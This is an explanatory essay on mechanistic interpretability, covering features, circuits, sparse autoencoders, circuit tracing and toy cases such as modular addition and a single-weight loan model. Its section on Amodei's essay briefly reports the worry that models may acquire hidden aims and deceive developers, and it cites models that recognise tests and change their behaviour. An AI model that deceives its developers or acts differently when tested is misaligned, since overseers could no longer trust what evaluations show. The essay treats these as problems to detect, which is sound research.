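# Limits of mechanistic interpretability for understanding and governing machine-learning systems

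## What mechanistic interpretability offers, and two kinds of question about a model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce its outputs. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name to the researcher Chris Olah and a series of blog posts that began in 2020, when he worked at OpenAI. Olah wanted to distinguish the work from a method then popular for image classifiers, which highlighted the pixels that had mattered most but left out the steps between input and output. Some people now use the label for any inspection of a model's insides, and others for the whole field of interpretability. In the strict sense, a researcher has to show at least some of the intermediate steps by which the input causes the output.

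Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that the builders of neural networks have to reverse-engineer their own product, whereas people usually reverse-engineer a machine because somebody else built it and kept the plans. The builders know the mathematics and wrote the training code, but they can't work out from either what poem the finished network will write. Companies and public bodies use trained models to help decide on loans, welfare checks and much else, and somebody has to answer for those decisions. Whether a good explanation of a model's insides would let them do so depends on what people ask them. The possible questions are easier to tell apart after looking at how the models work.

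### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. An input, say a sentence or a loan application, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit of the network, or neuron, multiplies the numbers that reach it by other numbers, the weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function. A neuron with two inputs a₁ and a₂ might compute

max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b),

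where w₁ and w₂ are weights and b is one more number that training sets in the same way. The result is an activation. It belongs to this one input, and neurons in the next layer take it as one of their own inputs. A forward pass is one trip through all the layers, from input to output. The weights stay fixed from one forward pass to the next, while every new input brings new activations.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, and most of these use a design called the transformer. A transformer handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one forward pass yields a probability for each possible next token. Every layer adds its results to a running list of numbers, the residual stream. After layer ℓ the stream therefore holds

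h_ℓ = h₀ + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h₀ encodes the input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, explain why this sum matters so much to researchers: it lets them split the computation into separate contributions and examine what each component added.

Training sets the weights. Developers choose the data, the design and a measure of error, but nobody picks the value of any single weight. For a language model, the error is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. A procedure called gradient descent shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, borrows Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown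 more than they are built". He compares developers to gardeners who control the water, the sunlight and the trellis but cannot foresee the exact shape of the plant.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

The obvious first step is to look for neurons that each stand for one thing, such as cats or bread. This worked to a degree in image classifiers. Amodei describes a car detector that combined signals from wheel detectors lower in the picture with other visual evidence. In language models, most neurons turned out to respond to a mix of unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide to the field, gives a toy version of the explanation that many researchers favour. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. No single neuron means anything, but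 each pair does. This scheme can also need far fewer neurons than one per concept, since a hundred neurons form 4,950 different pairs.

Researchers call such a recognisable pattern of activations a feature. Barez and colleagues also require the pattern to be causally relevant, meaning that strengthening or suppressing it changes what the model does about the concept. It is not enough for a pattern to appear whenever the text mentions bread.

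A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one task. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a language model that receives the sequence ABABA and predicts B. One group of components finds an earlier A and, together with other components, picks out the token that followed it. Identifying this group is a real but partial discovery about the mechanism. Some researchers want to reserve the word "mechanistic" for accounts that cover every step from input to output. Such an account would also have to explain how the model detects the repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier B to its final prediction.

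Researchers often use three tools. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to find out whether they contain some piece of information, such as the grammatical role of a word. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the output depends on the information, by copying activations from one forward pass into another and checking whether the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split activations into many features, few of which are active at once. These features are only candidates, and researchers then have to test the ones they care about. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

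### What Amodei hopes for

Amodei's April 2025 essay also explains the purpose of this research. His largest worry is that training could produce a model with aims its developers never intended, including a readiness to deceive them. Talking to the model may reveal something about its aims, but Amodei considers this as unreliable as asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Inspecting the model's internals would provide separate evidence, and he wants developers to keep it separate by not training models against the results, much as an examiner keeps the exam paper from students.

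Financial firms and operators of safety-critical systems hold back from using these models because nobody can set firm limits on how they might go wrong, and a few mistakes could do great harm. On this view, better interpretability would let developers set bounds on the possible errors. The essay also notes that the law blocks some uses outright. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where lenders must by law explain their decisions and so cannot use a model that nobody can explain. Interpretability might remove this obstacle.

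Amodei describes the finished tool as an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal most of a model's problems, and bets that it will exist within five to ten years. Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei proposes that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not ask governments to require the scans, because the practice was so undeveloped that a law could hardly specify what companies should do.

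The case for mechanistic interpretability seems strong when the concern is hidden aims. Behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but can never establish that it lacks one, and Barez and colleagues describe models that recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to it. If a deceptive model would behave well under testing anyway, some examination of its internals is hard to avoid. In the same survey, Barez and colleagues are more cautious about what the field can deliver so far. Explanations are often incomplete and scale badly to large models, and a researcher who has correctly identified a mechanism may still be unable to control the behaviour. They regard these as open problems, not fundamental barriers. They also note that much of the field assumes that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

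Even if the scan is built and works perfectly, the hopes in the essay require it to answer different kinds of question. Searching for hidden aims and setting a limit on errors both concern what the model will do next. Someone who has been refused a mortgage may instead want to know why, and whether anybody made a mistake.

### Forward and backward questions

In statistics, Gelman and Imbens's *Why ask Why?* (2013) describes this difference as one between studying the "effects of causes" and searching for the "causes of effects". One of its examples comes from American elections. The effect of a $100 donation to a challenger on that challenger's expected share of the vote may be hard to measure, but it is well defined as the outcome with the donation minus the outcome without it, everything else held the same. The question of why sitting members of Congress raise so much more money than their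 challengers has several possible answers. Donors may like to back a winner or want favours, or incumbents may be better known or better candidates. All of these could be true at once, to different degrees.

Gelman and Imbens conclude that a question about the causes of an effect does not in general have one well-defined answer, even for someone who has all possible data. They still find such questions useful, because a "why" question points to something existing models don't explain and leads to a series of "what if" questions that researchers can answer. If one small town has a cluster of cancers, for example, researchers can separately check whether the water contains a poison, whether the residents differ in some way from people elsewhere, and whether the cluster is just one of the few high counts expected by chance among so many towns.

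The same distinction applies to trained models. A forward question goes from cause to effect, such as what a model will do with a given input or what model a given set of training data will yield. A backward question goes from effect to cause, such as what data, training step or human choice accounts for a decision or trait, and what would have changed it. Both kinds can concern a single decision or the model as a whole.

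| | One decision | The whole model |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward question** | Will this model refuse an applicant with these savings? | If the lender adds last year's loans to the training data, will the new model refuse more people? |
| **Backward question** | Which past loans, or which choice by the lender, account for this refusal? | What in the data or the training made this model give low scores to applicants from one district? |

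Earlier papers have also drawn the distinction between the columns. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) separates explanations of a model's learning phase from explanations of its use phase. The use phase covers questions such as why the system flagged a particular transfer as suspicious. The learning phase covers how the model came to give weight to seemingly unimportant details, as well as the origin and quality of the data. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) goes further and sorts questions by whether they concern the world, the model or one decision. For example, why most successful applicants are men is a question about the world, and how a refused applicant could get a different result is a question about a decision.

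The words "forward" and "backward" already have other uses in machine learning. In *Is your model predicting the past?* (2022), a backward prediction draws on a person's background instead of on present measurements that affect the future outcome. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses "forward influence" for the effect of training examples on outputs, and "backward influence" for an experiment that trains the model on one of its outputs and measures how its behaviour on the training data changes. The closest precedent is probably *VBridge* (2021), a tool that helps clinicians examine predictions about their patients. Some clinicians worked forward from the patient's records to the prediction, while others started with the prediction and traced it back to the records. Both routes connect the prediction only to the patient's own records,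 not to the training data or the people who chose it.

Mechanistic interpretability most directly answers a question that is not in the table, which is how a particular input becomes a particular output. Amodei gives the example of a model that must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found that a feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" then activates Austin. This describes steps inside a forward pass. Anyone can learn the model's answer without it by typing in the question. It also doesn't identify which training documents produced the link between Dallas and Texas, or whether the link would have formed without some of them.

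The research sets out to explain computation, so this is not a criticism of it. Barez and colleagues define the field by its concern with how a model computes its output. They state that training-data attribution (methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to an output) generally falls outside the field, because those methods ignore the computation that connects the data to the output. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, criticize most mechanistic work for leaving out why the computations developed.

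Still, an account of the mechanism can help with the questions in the table. Running a model answers a forward question for only one input at a time, and nobody can run it on every input it will meet. Someone who understood the mechanism could draw conclusions about untested inputs, which a bound on errors requires. The account helps less directly with backward questions. Barez and colleagues describe researchers who use mechanistic analysis to guess where a behaviour came from and then search the training data to check the guess, which requires the data as well as the model.

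### A lender with three past loans

A very small model brings out the difference, because it has no hidden workings to blame. Suppose a lender wants to predict what a loan will earn from the borrower's savings. Call the savings x and the earnings y, both in thousands of euros. The lender has three past loans on record, written as pairs (x, y): (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 0). The model is

score = w · x,

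with a single weight w. Training consists of choosing the w that makes the sum of the squared errors, (y − wx)², as small as possible over the three loans. This is the method of least squares, and a little calculus gives the answer exactly:

w = (sum of x·y) / (sum of x²) = (1 + 4 + 0) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 5/14 ≈ 0.36.

A new applicant has savings of 2. The score is 2 × 5/14 ≈ 0.71. The lender approves loans that score at least 0.8, so it refuses this one.

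The forward pass is one multiplication, so anyone who has the weight can work out any applicant's score. They can also tell this applicant that savings of 2.24 would have reached the threshold. This is a complete mechanistic account of the model.

The backward question is which of the past loans accounts for the refusal. *Why ask Why?* recommends turning it into a set of "what if" questions, and here the lender can answer each one exactly by leaving out one loan and refitting the model. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on findings from the social sciences, rates "why" as the most demanding kind of question because answering it requires undoing something that happened and working out what would have followed.

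| Loans in the training data | w | Score for savings of 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5/14 ≈ 0.36 | 0.71 | refuse |
| Without (1, 1) | 4/13 ≈ 0.31 | 0.62 | refuse |
| Without (2, 2) | 1/10 = 0.10 | 0.20 | refuse |
| Without (3, 0) | 5/5 = 1.00 | 2.00 | approve |

The refusal depends on the third loan. Without it the applicant would have passed easily, while leaving out either of the others would only have lowered the score. This cannot be worked out from the weight, 5/14, because other loan histories give the same weight. If the past loans had been (1, 0.5), (2, 0) and (3, 1.5), the sum of x·y would still be 5 and the sum of x² would still be 14, so the lender would have had the same model and refused the same applicant. But the refusal would then depend on the second loan. Without it, w rises to 0.5 and the score to 1.0, while leaving out the first or the third still ends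 in a refusal. Two lenders could therefore have the same model, understand it perfectly, and owe their applicants different answers about which past loan led to the refusal.

The internals of a large model can offer clues to its origins. Such a model has billions of weights, and language models can sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, so an inspector may well find traces of particular examples. But the single-weight example shows that there is no general guarantee of this. The effect of one training example is also harder to measure in a large model. Refitting the lender's model without one loan takes a moment, but retraining a large language model once for every document in its training data is impractical, so researchers have to rely on estimates.

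The third loan is also only one correct explanation of the refusal, as Gelman and Imbens would lead one to expect. The lender set the threshold at 0.8, and the applicant would have passed at 0.7. The lender also chose to make the score a plain multiple of savings. If it had allowed a constant as well, so that score = a + w·x, least squares on the same three loans would have given a = 2 and w = −0.5, and the applicant would have scored 1.0 and been approved. That formula would also have given lower scores to people with more savings, which might have led the lender to re-examine the third loan. The refusal therefore has at least three true explanations, and which one matters depends on what the applicant or a court wants to put right.

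The most useful thing for the applicant to know about the third loan may be whether its record is accurate. Suppose the loan earned 3 and a clerk typed 0. With the corrected figure, w is 14/14 = 1, the score is 2, and the applicant gets the money. If the loan really earned nothing, the refusal rests on an accurate record, even if the rule is harsh. In both cases the lender's file contains the pair (3, 0) and the model has the weight 5/14, so somebody has to check the repayment history or ask the clerk to tell them apart.

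## A microprocessor and a small neural network, each visible in full

The lender's model had one weight, so seeing the weight was much the same as understanding the model. In larger systems, someone can see every part and still not understand how the system works. Many neuroscientists hope that recording enough of the brain in enough detail will eventually explain it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this idea on a machine that they could record completely and already knew how to explain.

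### A chip with every transistor on record

The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team, Visual6502, had stripped the casing off the chip, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of three video games on it (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated the games as if they were an animal's behaviours.

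They also said beforehand that a successful analysis would lead towards the description of a processor that electrical engineering students learn. In that description, the processor reads an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded instruction switches on other parts of the chip, such as a unit that adds numbers held in small stores called registers. The adding unit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

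Neuroscientists often infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording tried the equivalent on a microprocessor, jamming one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of another 200 stopped two, and any one of a further 186 stopped only one. Jamming any of the rest made no difference. No transistor is specialised for a game, though the results taken at face value imply that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. The transistors carry out simple general functions, and the games happen to need different ones while they start up.

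Another standard method is the tuning curve, which plots how often a neuron fires against some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and plotted this against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper has a direct part in setting it. Jonas and Kording attributed the tuning to differences between stages of the game.

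The remaining analyses went much the same way:

| Analysis | Result | What the known design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several distinct "types" | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs look almost independent, but the group does not | The parts interact very simply, yet the statistics resemble those of brains |
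| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions, much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences between regions, but in Pitfall no influence of the accumulator, which holds running results, on the registers | The accumulator does influence the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six signals | Signals that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both exist, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

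Several of these results are true, but Jonas and Kording object that nobody could get from them to the engineer's description of the chip, even with perfect data. They acknowledge that they recorded only the games starting up, with nobody playing, and that they applied textbook methods naively. They did not conclude that the chip is beyond understanding. They could have looked for an adder if they had been able to make the chip repeat one calculation, or had known in advance that processors contain adders.

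The wiring diagram was good enough to run the games in simulation, so one could find out what the chip would do with any program by running it. Jonas and Kording could do this before they began their analyses, and they still thought those analyses did not explain how the chip worked.

### A short recipe and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made a related argument about trained networks. A programmer can write under 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and training sets its millions of weights. Researchers can look up every weight, compute every activation and repeat any experiment, but they can't say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by listing all the arithmetic.

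Lillicrap and Kording argue that what is missing is compactness. A useful account has to work and be short enough for one person to pass on to another. As a demanding test, they suggest asking whether the account would let a programmer write a good network directly, without training it.

Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable list for the board game Go, where any small set of rules leaves much of the skill unexplained. Image recognition looks similar to Go. Researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the shrunken versions. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the complexity of the world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children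 and clowns often hold them. No short law yields these facts, so a system that knows as much as people do has to store them.

Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying how networks learn. The design, the measure of error and the learning rule fit in a few pages, and someone who understands them can build variants for other tasks. But this description is short only if it refers to the training data without including them. Lillicrap and Kording accept that the data are not compact either. A person could read through all the images and labels without grasping them as a whole. This matters to a refused loan applicant, because an error in a past loan record would be in the data, not in the few pages of code.

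They still expect good models where the world is simple, and they allow that somebody may one day find a compact language for the harder cases.

### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known success of mechanistic interpretability came on a simple task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the sum starts again from zero when it reaches 113, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. For a long time the network got those pairs right and most of the others wrong. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

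Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights. It is easier to follow modulo 12. Each number becomes an angle, in steps of 360°/12 = 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine:

10 → (0.50, −0.87)

3 → (0, 1)

It then combines them with the school formulas for the sum of two angles A and B:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B = 0.50 · 0 − (−0.87) · 1 = 0.87

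sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B = (−0.87) · 0 + 0.50 · 1 = 0.50

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is where 1 sits on the clock face. To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate c. Writing C for the candidate's angle, the score is

cos(A + B) · cos C + sin(A + B) · sin C = cos(A + B − C).

The right answer, 1, scores exactly 1. Its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close, and with 113 numbers on the circle the neighbours would score 0.998. The network gets round this by doing the same calculation on several circles with different step sizes and adding up the scores. Here is the effect of adding a circle with steps of 150°:

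| Candidate answer to 10 + 3 | Steps of 30° | Steps of 150° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 and 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 and 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 and 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The highest-scoring wrong answer now has half the score of the right answer. The real network used five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113.

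Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening in the network. Of the 512 neurons in its main layer, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the error by 3%, from a tiny starting value, and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing the five step sizes from the network's scores reduced it to guessing, while removing everything else slightly improved its performance. The researchers learned much more about the network than Jonas and Kording learned about the chip. It helped that they could recognise trigonometry, just as an engineer looking for adders would have had an easier time with the 6502.

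The task may even pass Lillicrap and Kording's test. Andrey Gromov constructed a solution directly for a simpler kind of network, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). The analysis of the trained network shows that trained weights can be readable, but it doesn't refute the argument about compactness, because modular addition is closer to noughts and crosses than to balloons. Nanda and colleagues noted that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models solve much harder tasks with many more circuits.

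Knowing the mechanism also helped to explain the training. Nanda and colleagues measured, throughout the run, how well the network did using only the five circles and how much worse it did without them. The trigonometric circuit started to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay, a part of the training procedure that pushes weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never made this improvement. These findings answer a backward question about what in the training produced the model's ability to handle new pairs. To answer it, the researchers needed the network at every stage of training and had to train it again under other conditions.

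The formula leaves other backward questions open. It does not explain why training led to step sizes of 14 and 35 rather than others. It also does not show which 30% of the pairs the network was trained on, just as the lender's weight did not show the past loans.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that similar networks could solve the same task in a different way. They worked modulo 59 and varied the strength of attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each token draws on the others. With ordinary attention, the networks seemed to use the trigonometric method, which the researchers named the Clock. When they held attention constant, they found a method they called the Pizza.

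The Pizza takes the average of the two points on the circle. For 10 + 3 modulo 12, the midpoint of (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.07). It lies inside the circle, in the direction 15°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which "slice" the midpoint falls in. The right answer's score then depends on how far apart the two inputs are:

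score of the right answer = |cos((A − B)/2)|.

For 10 + 3 this is 0.26, and for 6 + 7, which has the same answer, it is 0.97. The Clock gives both a score of 1. The Pizza fails completely when the inputs sit opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre of the circle. This happens for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, although their answers are 8 and 10. Using several circles mostly fixes this. When Zhong and colleagues cut one Pizza network down to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. The complete network and the Clock network both got every sum right.

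Testing only the answers would have shown no difference between the two methods, and the training data were the same. Stronger attention favoured the Clock, and widening the network moved the point at which networks switched between them. Some networks appeared to mix the methods, and only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

Later work disputes how different the two methods are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They analysed all the neurons that used the same circle as a group, instead of one at a time, and found that both networks showed the disc-shaped pattern that the Pizza predicts. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise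 naturally in practice. McCracken and colleagues go further and fit all the earlier accounts into one scheme, in which each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates and the network picks the number the groups have in common. On their analysis, neurons in the first layer add waves, whereas Nanda and colleagues had described them as multiplying waves.

Whether a small change in training yields a different algorithm depends on how finely one describes the algorithm. The claim probably holds for the details but may not hold for the general strategy. Nanda and colleagues' formula for the final scores has lasted better than their account of the steps before it. Researchers spent nearly three years revising the explanation of a network that performs one kind of addition, although they agreed on what it would output.

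### How many explanations one network allows

The dispute so far concerned different networks, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a single network can have several explanations that pass the same tests equally well. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible explanation.

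One common way to explain a network is to find a circuit that reproduces its behaviour and then interpret the circuit's parts. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network separately and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

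Researchers can also start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that carry it out. Many algorithms compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and accepted a match only if altering the neurons changed the output exactly as altering the corresponding step of the algorithm would. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

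As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. Training a network on more functions at once, up to about four, reduced the counts, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. A larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

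Some of these competing explanations exist because the tests are lenient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a small network that copies its input into two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A alone reproduces the behaviour, and so does B alone, so preferring the smallest circuit does not help to choose between them. If researchers set A to 0 while the input is 1, the full network still outputs 1 because B is intact, but the circuit that contains only A outputs 0. Only the explanation that includes both copies also passes tests that change single parts in this way. But the XOR matches passed a test of this general kind, so stricter testing may reduce the number of explanations without always reducing it to one.

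These experiments used toy networks, but work in 2026 found similar effects in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with the same function in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can account for the same task almost equally well. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of models, and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

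Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit the same network. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists don't consider this a problem. An explanation that predicts a network's behaviour and lets people control it may be good enough, even if other explanations work equally well. This seems right for a developer who wants to fix a fault, provided the fix works.

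Having several equally good circuits is more troubling when an explanation serves as evidence about a decision. Suppose one circuit for a credit model uses the applicant's postcode and another, which fits equally well, does not. A lender could then choose which one to show the regulator. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studies circuits filed as regulatory evidence. It varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so a lender could not defend its choice by saying the circuits are equivalent.

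### Two defences of mechanistic explanation

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi defend the search for mechanisms in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They require an explanation to concern the model itself, name real causes inside it and be falsifiable. It must also be faithful, meaning that it fits how the model works.

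Modular addition is good evidence for a modest version of the thesis. The circles were in the weights, nobody had designed them, and predictions based on them held up when Nanda and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the network. The XOR results count against a stronger version, in which each network has only one explanation. McCracken and colleagues' work suggests a compromise, since accounts that conflict over individual neurons may agree at a more general level. The thesis does not settle whether that works for a model that needs knowledge of the world, and a network could contain an explanation that is far too long for anybody to follow.

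In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that safety requires knowing how an AI system works as a whole. They object that much research on explaining AI divides a system into pieces and explains these separately, without showing how they work together. They argue that researchers should look for this overall organisation with the coordinated strategies that biologists use to discover mechanisms.

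Jonas and Kording's study supports Kästner and Crook's diagnosis and doesn't undermine the advice, even though the methods that failed on the chip came from the life sciences. Jonas and Kording applied those methods one by one and missed how the chip was organised, that is, which parts fetch, decode and add, and how these fit together. They suggested isolating one computation and starting with a theory of what the parts might be, which is close to a coordinated strategy. Nanda and colleagues worked in roughly this way. The chip study therefore still leaves good reason to look inside a system, but even a complete inventory of its parts won't be enough to understand it.

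Lillicrap and Kording's preference for studying the training recipe over the trained network is less convincing as a general rule. It is good advice for someone who wants to build another network or change how one learns. But Zhong and colleagues' training code was short and readable, and reading it would not have shown how the trained networks did addition. They had to train the networks and look inside, and other researchers then had to look again.

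## Reading the parts of a language model

The addition network had 512 neurons in its main layer and did one task that mathematicians already understood. A language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and nobody can list in advance what they should be doing. In most attempts to read such a model since 2023, researchers have first looked for units that each mean something, then worked out how those units combine to produce an answer.

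### Splitting activations into features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a very small language model, a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. A rater tried to say what each neuron responded to, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could think of no hypothesis. The usual explanation was that concepts share neurons, which researchers call superposition. The team used a sparse autoencoder to split the 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* lists features for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text, and the requests that browsers send to web servers.

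A sparse autoencoder takes in a list of activations x and tries to reproduce it after passing it through a much longer list f, which holds one number per feature:

f = max(0, E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

Here E and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and x̂ is the reproduction. Each column of D is the pattern of neuron activations that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small over millions of activations:

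loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the squared error of the reproduction. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the total feature activity, which encourages the autoencoder to reproduce each x with few features. The patterns in D must all have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making f tiny and D huge.

Suppose the word "cat" makes neurons 1 and 2 fire at strength 1 and leaves neuron 3 at 0, so that x = (1, 1, 0). An autoencoder with one feature per neuron can reproduce x exactly by setting two features to 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with a cat feature whose pattern is (0.71, 0.71, 0) can also reproduce x exactly by setting that one feature to 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the cat feature, even though no one specified it in advance.

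The penalty on feature strength also weakens the features that the autoencoder keeps. If a feature ought to have strength s, the value that minimises (s − f)² + λf is f = s − λ/2, or zero when s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the cat feature shrinks from 1.41 to 1.31, and the autoencoder drops anything weaker than 0.1. Some later designs avoid the shrinking by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, but they still lose faint ones. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained such an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 on the reproduced activations, it did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

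Researchers also have to name the features, usually by reading the texts that activate them most strongly, and a feature can respond to more than its name suggests. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to unrelated text.

### A graph for one prompt

Like a list of a microprocessor's parts, a list of features doesn't show how the parts work together. Circuit tracing, a method Anthropic researchers published in March 2025, traces the connections between features. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input to a layer's neurons and predicts their output. In the cross-layer version, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers. The researchers can then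 replace the model's neurons with the transcoder's features.

The substitute is far from perfect. On its own, the largest one agreed with the original model about the next token only about half the time. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms that make every activation match the original exactly. They also freeze attention at the values it had for that prompt. What remains between the features is plain multiplication and addition:

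contribution of feature s to feature t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

The prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The Texas feature has activation 2 and a weight of 0.6 towards a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 1.2. The "capital" feature has activation 1 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 0.5. If the correction terms add 0.3, the Austin feature receives 2.0 in all, and the features do not explain 15% of that.

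The graph has a node for every active feature, input token, correction term and likely output, and an arrow for every contribution one node makes to another. A program deletes the arrows that matter least to the answer, and a person groups similar features and interprets what remains. The graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the model answered Sacramento.

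*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Earlier researchers had studied only a handful of tasks, picked because they looked tractable, so this was a large step up. Reading one graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Because the method freezes attention, a graph can show what the model did with the tokens it drew on but not why it drew on those tokens.

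### What the features turned out to be worth

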